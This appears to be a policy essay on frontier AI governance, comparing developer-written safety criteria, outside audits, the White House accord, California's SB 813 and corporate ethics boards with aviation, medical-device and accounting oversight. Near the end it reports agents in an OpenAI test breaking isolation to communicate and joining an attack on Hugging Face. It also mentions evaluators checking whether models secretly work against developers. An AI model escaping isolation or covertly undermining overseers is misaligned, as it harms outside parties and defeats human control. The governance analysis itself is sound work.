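The range was wide enough for Anthropic to defend either answer, and it gave the less convenient one. It did so after an outside body had published an estimate, in a document that investors could sue over. This suggests that letting developers set their own requirements works better when someone else can see the evidence. The public still saw only part of that evidence, because Anthropic removed sensitive material from METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that most information about the risks of these models still comes from the companies.

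Anthropic does not argue that developers should set their own safety requirements permanently. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei's proposals for legislation would require independent tests and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A law that bound every developer would remove the excuse that rivals are less careful. It might also suit a large company that can afford to comply, so the details of the proposal should be examined, but this does not justify leaving the decision with developers.

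### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a test case for letting manufacturers do part of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them. The reasons resemble those for letting AI developers specify their own safety requirements. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone, and the agency could not easily hire enough people to repeat their work.

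Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours did not apply to an unwanted activation of MCAS, because Boeing had classified it as less than catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The lower classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful, and FAA officials did not fully understand the change.

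After an investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in that role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

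A frontier developer makes a similar classification when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it decides the model has not, the strictest safeguards never apply, however well written they are. The 737 MAX case suggests that a regulator should make that judgement itself, or at least see all the evidence behind it, even if the maker does the testing.

Boeing faced stricter outside checks than frontier AI developers do. The FAA had written the safety limit, and Boeing could not sell the aircraft without the FAA's certificate. Frontier developers mostly write their own limits and, in the United States, need no general safety approval before a release. Their mistakes may also take longer to surface. Two similar crashes within five months led investigators to MCAS, whereas a developer that underestimates how much a model helps with biological weapons might learn of its mistake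 only after an attack, and only if someone traced the attack to the model.

In other respects the comparison is too harsh. Boeing's analysis of MCAS was confidential, while anyone can read and criticise a frontier safety framework. Engineers also had established methods that would have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor, so the main failures were in disclosure and oversight. Testers of a frontier model may miss a dangerous ability even if they are honest and share everything.

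The remedy would also be harder to apply to frontier AI. After the crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegation, and the FAA took back some approvals from Boeing. The FAA could do this because it had certified aircraft for decades and still employed people who knew how. No government has comparable experience with frontier models. A government that took over the whole task from developers now would have to hire many of their staff to do it.

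## Who writes the standard that outside auditors check against?

Boeing's employees could keep damaging evidence about MCAS from the FAA because the agency relied on them to pass it on. Frontier AI developers now promise to let outside auditors see such evidence directly, which could reduce governments' need to hire their own specialists. How much this protects the public depends on what the auditors check.

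An audit compares what a company does with a written standard. The auditor judges only whether the two match, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what a pass means.

Suppose the triage company's own procedure is to test each new version on 30 critical cases and release it if it misses none. An auditor who holds the company to that procedure would find the test records, confirm that a clinician had labelled the cases, and pass the company. But missing none of 30 cases proves little about the miss rate. If a public authority required evidence that the model misses no more than 1 per cent of critical patients, the auditor would have to fail the company on the same records.

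Auditors also need standards for their own work, such as how many records to sample and which relationships with a client disqualify them. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from the standards a system has to meet. Either a weak standard for the system or a careless audit can produce a misleading pass.

### The White House accord

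On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord commits each company to four layers of control.

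| Layer | What the company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Which results are dangerous and how much risk is too much |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | The team's powers |
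| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they test and who sees the report |
| Independent board committee | To have directors receive all these reports and make sure the company fixes any problems | What the directors must do about a serious finding |

The committee is a form of ethics board whose members are company directors.

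Under the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Since the company decides what its controls are intended to do, a developer with undemanding controls could pass as easily as one with strict controls.

The accord contains no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It also does not set a testing method or require companies to publish the auditors' reports, according to the National Law Review. Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

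The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will also write any common standard. Working together on one carries a legal risk for them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to avoid the common standards that would matter most, those strict enough to delay a release.

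The accord is more useful as a draft of future law. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations. Regulators could then add minimum standards for auditors' independence, methods and reports, as the National Law Review suggests.

On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. According to CNA (2026), by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and should also announce a process for introducing its controls. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

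An auditor could therefore start a month before the company has minimum standards to check against. The auditor could then point out gaps in a draft, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later judge its own advice. The standards are also internal, so two companies can set different minimums and both keep the promise.

Two people who audit technology companies have criticised the accord on these grounds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might have helped design the controls it reviews, or might agree to a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent review of auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm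 A-LIGN makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to the article's summary, a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut.

Both have a commercial interest in such rules. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and stricter entry requirements would keep out cheaper competitors. But anyone can read the accord and confirm that it does not define an independent auditor.

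OpenAI's first choices under the accord show how loosely a company can interpret "auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company gave four organisations access to resources such as source code, training data and unreleased models. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

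Most of this is open-ended evaluation, in which experts look for failures that nobody has written down in advance. It doesn't rely on a criterion that could be weak, and it may find more failures than an audit would. But it doesn't produce a pass-or-fail result that a regulator could compare across companies. The results may also be hard to generalise. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings.

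### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues argue that writing a fixed set of AI audit standards is both insufficient and harmful, because it produces many inconsistent documents that soon go out of date and that companies ignore. They propose an AI Audit Standards Board with an explicit mandate to write the standards and keep revising them.

Their first argument against fixed standards is that AI products change quickly. Within a year, ChatGPT moved from one underlying model to another, learned to interpret images and gained an image generator. An audit standard written for the original product would have missed most of these changes. Larger models can also develop abilities that nobody predicted, and users can build new things from an unchanged model. In early 2023, for example, programmers linked several copies of a language model into AutoGPT, a program that pursued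 multi-step plans. Earlier audits had not tested for this. Finally, changes elsewhere can make a model riskier. A model that poses no biological risk today may pose one after someone releases better software for designing proteins.

The board would have auditors examine how a company works as well as what it produces. They would look at its governance, data collection, training and monitoring after release, because some faults, such as tampered training data, may leave no visible trace in the finished model. They would also assess its safety culture, as American aviation regulators do when they ask employees how seriously their company takes safety. People harmed by AI systems would have a say in what auditors examine, as would developers and regulators.

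Such a board could require the triage company to undergo a new audit whenever a hospital starts using the ranking to decide whom to send home. Under a fixed standard, a pass from the previous year might still count even though a miss would now have much worse consequences.

Frequent revision makes results harder to compare from year to year, and companies could reasonably complain if the criterion changed halfway through a project. The board could reduce both problems by announcing changes in advance and stating how long each pass remains valid. Deciding who should appoint the board would be harder. Manheim and colleagues cite precedents as varied as the US drug regulator, the International Atomic Energy Agency (an intergovernmental body), and the private bodies that write accounting standards. A private board could write sampling rules, but it would have no more right than JTC 21 to decide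 how many missed patients are acceptable.

### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show their methods would achieve them. The law would require each AI company to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, which would write detailed requirements for its clients, check that they complied and enforce the rules. The government would monitor the results and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

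Under this approach, a health ministry would set a limit of 1 per cent on critical patients missed in triage, perhaps with a separate limit for children. One private regulator might require a large test before sale, while another might accept a smaller test if the hospital reviewed every critical patient's ranking afterwards. The triage company could choose between them, but each regulator would have to show that its clients' models stayed within the ministry's limits.

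A private regulator would have more power than a notified body, which checks products against requirements that others have written. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, while self-regulation doesn't hold companies to what the public wants. Private regulators could pay for scarce experts, and would want to invent cheaper and better tests to attract clients. The government would still make the value judgement, as it does in Levy and Perl's proposal for a public failure rate.

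The scheme works only if the government can state the outcome in terms it can measure. A ministry could count missed patients, but it could not reasonably wait for biological attacks to happen and count those. For that kind of risk, it would have to license regulators based on their methods, and it would need enough expertise to assess them.

### What became of California's SB 813

In January 2026, California's Senate Bill 813 resembled a regulatory market. In the version that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes, a state commission would designate private "independent verification organizations", each of which would write its own requirements and certify the AI models that met them. The commission would assess whether an applicant's plan ensured acceptable mitigation of risk. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued that these organizations could adapt to new technology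 faster than fixed rules could. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, as well as the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

By June, the bill called for the commission to write the standards itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a minimum standard that would have covered compliance with state law and an advanced one that would have identified systems that did substantially better. The commission's seven members would have represented AI businesses, academia, civil society, workers, accountants and the Attorney General. The advanced standard would have included criteria for whether a system's risk was appropriate, given its purpose and the people it affected. This came close to a public risk acceptance criterion, although companies could have ignored it.

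The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport. On 24 August, amendments removed the commission and the state-written standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed the amendments in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. OpenAI, a member of the alliance, supported the bill, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

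Governor Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates verification organisations that propose their own benchmarks and methods. No company has to hire one. A company may pay the organisation that assesses it, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for ending a designation, taking into account factors including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit against a standard identified under the law is relevant but does not settle the case.

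The Business Software Alliance argues that the law requires too little of verifiers, who need no minimum experience or independent validation of their methods. The group also fears that companies will feel obliged to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits. If it is right on both points, companies could buy weak audits for legal protection.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets rules for anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that these auditors must register with the state from 2029. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for what is being audited. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and open the register that year. He also asked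 for recommendations on placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But the two new laws still let frontier developers set much of the standard they are audited against. The audits assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and the main state law on frontier safety, SB 53, requires a developer to follow a framework it wrote itself.

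Other American laws and bills from 2026 go further in some respects:

- Illinois requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. The Assembly committee's analysis of the Illinois bill describes auditors with access to all the materials they reasonably need, full reports for state officials and published summaries. The auditors check compliance with a law that largely mirrors California's, so the developer's own framework again supplies much of the criterion.
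- A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal centre license verifiers, set their qualifications and discipline them. Large developers would have to retain one twice a year. The verifier would also judge whether the developer's framework was adequate, which neither state law clearly requires.
- California's SB 1119 requires child safety audits of companion chatbots, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports. In the version before the Assembly in July, the Attorney General would have set professional standards for the auditors.

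The federal draft comes closest to solving the problem of company-written criteria, but it dates from June and Congress has not passed it. Crowell & Moring says Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes third-party evaluation.

### Breast implants and Enron

Medical devices and company accounts show how these arrangements can fail. The table compares them with the proposals for AI.

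| Arrangement | Who writes the criterion | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices before 2010 | Legislators and standards bodies | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| US company accounts before 2002 | A private accounting board | Company, often its managers | Company |
| US company accounts since 2002 | A private accounting board | Independent directors | Company |
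| White House accord | Each company, perhaps with the other signatories | Company | Open; often the company |
| Audit standards board | The board | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Regulatory market | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write the details | Company, from a licensed list | Company |
| SB 813 | State law, verifiers and, for frontier safety, often the company | Company | Usually the company, but never by result |

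Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants by the time French authorities stopped sales in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed PIP's quality system since 1997. It inspected PIP eight times in about ten years and announced each inspection in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial gel.

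Nobody disputed that the implants should contain the approved gel, so the criterion was adequate, but the rules for the audit were weak. In the *Schmitt* case (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, and had to act only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The patient who brought the case argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too, but a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

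EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years, with tests on samples. An AI auditor would need similar powers, because a developer could release a different version from the one it showed the auditor, or leave the worst test results out of the file. The access OpenAI has promised its evaluators would help if they can choose which records to look at.

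Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, present the TÜV organisations as a model for AI. After a brewery boiler exploded in Germany in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association that grew into a respected system. The PIP case complicates that model. A boiler's owner has a strong interest in an honest inspection because an explosion could kill the owner's workers, whereas PIP profited from deceiving its inspector while patients bore the risk.

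The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. The criterion itself was weak, because a company could generally leave a partnership out if independent investors supplied at least 3 per cent of its capital. Enron built partnerships around that threshold, and some fell short of it. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. Enron had paid the firm about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

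The accounting profession wrote its own auditing rules, and audit firms reviewed one another. Around the time of Enron's collapse, the rival firm Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality controls and gave a favourable verdict.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, under federal supervision. The board writes auditing standards for listed companies, inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. It is funded mainly by a compulsory levy on listed companies, so no single audit firm or client can threaten its budget. The same law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, although the company still pays the auditor.

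In 2023 the board's inspectors reported serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, and in 2024 the share was 39 per cent. These figures overstate the problem, because the inspectors pick risky audits and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. Even so, they suggest that an inspector with legal powers finds faults that friendly rivals overlook. Auditors have also tried to evade the inspectors. KPMG obtained confidential lists showing which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and agreed in 2019 to pay $50 million to settle the case.

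An AI audit standards board would need the power to inspect auditors and punish bad ones, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can in US financial auditing. If it only wrote standards, it would resemble the accounting profession's self-regulation before Enron. California has created a register of auditors and rules about their independence, but has no public standard for what a frontier model must achieve. The White House accord includes independent directors, as the 2002 audit reforms did, but no public inspector.

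### When the audited company pays

An auditor that expects to be hired again has a reason to please the client, even without a bonus for a favourable report. Neither Andersen nor TÜV Rheinland needed such a bonus. SB 813's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result of the audit is sensible, but it would leave the incentive to please the client in place.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a random half of the 473 factories in their study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

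Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. It also relied on measurements that were easy to repeat, which is realistic for a triage model but less so for a frontier model's risk of helping with an attack.

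Anthropic has chosen an evaluator that does other business with it. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Accenture, a consulting company, will test Anthropic's models from the inside and that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers called for such evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Accenture appears not to meet that condition. Like Andersen at Enron, it could put its other contracts at risk by reporting an unwelcome finding.

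Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It is in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. That would remove the financial conflict, but not every doubt about independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, but METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

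### Would private regulators compete to be lenient?

In a regulatory market, a company both chooses and pays its regulator. Critics object that private regulators would win clients by being easy to satisfy. Credit rating agencies show how this can happen. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they created, and could switch to another agency. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

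Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would license private regulators and could revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes. A lenient regulator might gain clients for a while, but it would risk losing all of them at once. This threat works only if the government notices the leniency and is willing to act on it.

In triage, the ministry could quickly notice if a private regulator's tests were too lenient. Suppose the regulator oversees models at 20 hospitals, each with 1,000 critical patients a year. At the limit of 1 per cent, the models would miss 200 of these patients a year. If lenient tests let the rate rise to 2 per cent, the models would miss 400, and the ministry would see the difference within a year as long as hospitals reported honestly.

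Catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge a regulator by whether they occur. Suppose the government will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophe among a regulator's clients, but the regulator lets the risk rise to 1 in 100. The regulator would still have about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent under the proper limit. To catch a lenient regulator earlier, the government would have to inspect its tests and its clients, as the accounting oversight board inspects audits. That would take much of the expertise that the private market was supposed to supply.

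Revoking a licence is also difficult when there are few alternatives. Andersen's collapse after Enron left only four large accounting firms. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of charging the firm, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the number to three. US regulators never revoked the official recognition of any of the three largest credit rating agencies after 2008. Only a few organisations have experience evaluating AI, so a government might hesitate to revoke the licence of one that oversaw several frontier developers.

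A government could also revoke licences for the wrong reasons. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration had distrusted many safety evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. An administration with that view could use its licensing power to exclude the strictest evaluators. Listing the grounds for removal in law, as SB 813 partly does, would make this harder, especially if verifiers could appeal to a court.

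## What should an ethics board decide?

An auditor can report that a developer's controls are weak, but someone at the company still has to decide how to act on the report. Many AI companies have set up an ethics board to help with such decisions. Ethics boards differ in their powers. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes ethics committees as bodies that approve and monitor AI projects, but in its Sony example, the committee gives project teams feedback and guidance on their proposals.

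### Four bodies and what each can compel

| Body | Example | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Google's and Axon's outside boards | Nothing, though members can publish their advice or resign |
| Company body with binding powers | Meta's Oversight Board | Meta must restore or remove a particular post |
| Committee of the board of directors | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI must add safeguards, or delay or halt a release |
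| Research ethics committee | A hospital's or university's committee | Researchers must change a study or abandon it |

The committees of directors promised in the White House accord are also board committees, but the accord does not give them a veto.

Research ethics committees get their power from law. In the United States, they must review most federally funded research on people and most trials of medical devices. A committee needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. If it rejects a study, the institution's managers cannot overrule it. In the EU, a clinical investigation of a medical device cannot start if an ethics committee has given a negative opinion.

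These committees decide how much risk is acceptable in each study. Under American rules, they must judge whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, but must disregard the possible long-range effects of applying what the study finds. A committee could therefore approve a study of how well a model teaches volunteers laboratory skills without considering whether the published results might help someone make a weapon. Its authority also ends with the study, so it has no say over whether a company later sells the product.

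### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices that affect how much a board can reduce risk: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

An ethics board should above all be responsible for model releases, because the company can still hold back a dangerous model at that point. The board can also advise the directors, help to assess risks, review risk management, interpret the company's ethics principles, or hear from whistleblowers. Advice to directors achieves little if they care mainly about profit. Helping with risk assessments can backfire if staff work less carefully because they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

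A board's legal structure determines whether the company can ignore it. An internal board learns more about the company, but managers can dissolve it, and its members may fear for their jobs. An external board can bind the company by contract. For its Oversight Board, Meta created a trust and funded it several years in advance. The trust funds a separate company that hires the board's members, so Meta can't stop their pay after an unwelcome decision, although it did choose the trustees. Even with a contract, the worst legal consequence for a company that defies its board is liability for breach of contract.

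Google's experience shows how much the choice of members matters. In 2019 it announced an external advisory council of eight people, and closed it about a week later. Employees had petitioned to remove two controversial members, and a third had resigned in protest at how Google set up the council. It closed too early for anyone to know whether it would have influenced any product. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should usually choose a board's first members. They also argue that a company shouldn't be able to remove members for their decisions.

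An ethics board's voting rules can decide the outcome of a case. Suppose a board of four splits evenly over releasing a model. If the company needs the board's approval, the model is not released, but if the board has to vote to stop the release, it goes ahead. A board that can meet only when the company calls a meeting may never get to vote in an emergency.

A board without binding powers can still use publicity. In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, accepted its paid outside advisers' recommendation not to put face recognition in its cameras. In June 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first, and nine of the 11 advisers resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time. The resignations may have contributed to the pause, but they also removed the people most willing to object. In December 2025 police in Edmonton,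 Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition.

An ethics board needs information and staff time as well as money. Meta's board had a budget of $20 million a year and 22 part-time members when Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023. Axon's board held two official meetings a year. A board that meets twice a year can comment on a policy but can hardly check the tests for each new model. Boards also depend on what the company chooses to show them, so Schuett and colleagues recommend comparing managers' reports with those of internal auditors, outside experts and trusted employees.

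Meta's board has the money and independence that Axon's lacked, but its binding power covers only content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. A company may find it easier to give up control over a single post than over a product its revenue depends on.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has given a committee power over its main product. At first the committee could only make recommendations, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Fortune (2024) reported that he had left and that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) described a panel of four that could halt a release over dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or harm to users' mental health.

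In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, says the most important concession is that the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A Foundation committee is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions in these areas. The contract is not public, so outsiders don't know which actions it covers.

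Kolter testified in a May 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said OpenAI had not pushed back. This is the best evidence that a committee of directors can slow down a frontier developer. But OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee stepped in, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delays made the models safer.

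A veto over releases did not help in July 2026, when OpenAI's models caused harm during testing. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. They resumed testing on 7 July, after the agents had crashed a server. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings before the attack.

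Part-time directors could not have watched the tests hour by hour, but they could have required the company to stop a test automatically after certain warnings and to tell them within a day. Writing and enforcing such a rule takes staff, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to oversee the company.

The Foundation strengthened the committee in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, points out that he and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation can replace the company's directors at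 any time, but most of the people who would decide to do so are company directors themselves.

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI and the Foundation over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

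### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, has more power over who runs the company than over what it releases. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can't dismiss the chief executive itself, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide on releases.

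The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The new share structure protects the trust from investors. The trust's shares elect most of the board, and one share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on the remaining directors and on general shareholder matters. Public investors therefore cannot win a contested vote for any board seat unless the founders or the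 trust agree.

The same structure also gives managers more influence. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from needing an independent nominations and governance committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

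Voting rules do not remove financial pressure. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and a long pause would cut the revenue it needs to pay for it. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting that balance wrong. OpenAI's directors are supposed to set shareholders' interests aside on safety questions.

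The trust's power over the board is best suited to slow problems, such as directors who repeatedly ignore warnings. It would probably take too long to stop a release planned for the following week, because the trust would have to replace directors, who would then have to replace or overrule the chief executive. The trust has no public record of removing a director over safety, so it isn't clear how serious a problem would have to be before it did.

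### Should a board write the requirement itself?

Boards are close to the product and can act before lawmakers do. Google DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Axon's board persuaded the company to hold back face recognition when the United States had no federal law on it. At its next meeting, a board at the triage company could demand a separate test on children, while the committee writing the EU's AI standards took more than five years to complete its first standard for the AI Act.

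Speed is a good reason to let a board add safeguards, but a weaker reason to let it decide how many missed patients are acceptable, because the company usually chooses and pays the members. Even research ethics committees, which have legal powers, can have this conflict of interest, since some are businesses that charge for each review. In an investigation reported in 2009, the US Government Accountability Office sent three of these businesses a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it as unsafe, but the third approved it. Three committees are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the test shows that a committee with the power to refuse a study may still fail to review it carefully.

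Boards vary more in technical expertise than critics sometimes suggest. Kolter and Christiano can follow the details of a model evaluation, and OpenAI's committee seems to lack time and staff more than knowledge. Many other boards do lack technical expertise. Schuett and colleagues expect most members of an ethics board to lack the specific expertise needed to review a company's risk management.

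A company that fixed all of this could still face the objection that its board does not answer to the public. Suppose the triage company's board consisted of unpaid emergency doctors and statisticians with full access to the model. They would know enough to judge the risk and would gain nothing from a lenient limit, but patients could neither choose nor remove them. OpenAI's committee is a partial exception, since elected attorneys general negotiated its powers and can go to court over the agreement. But they did not negotiate a limit on risk, so the company and its committee still decide how dangerous a model may be.

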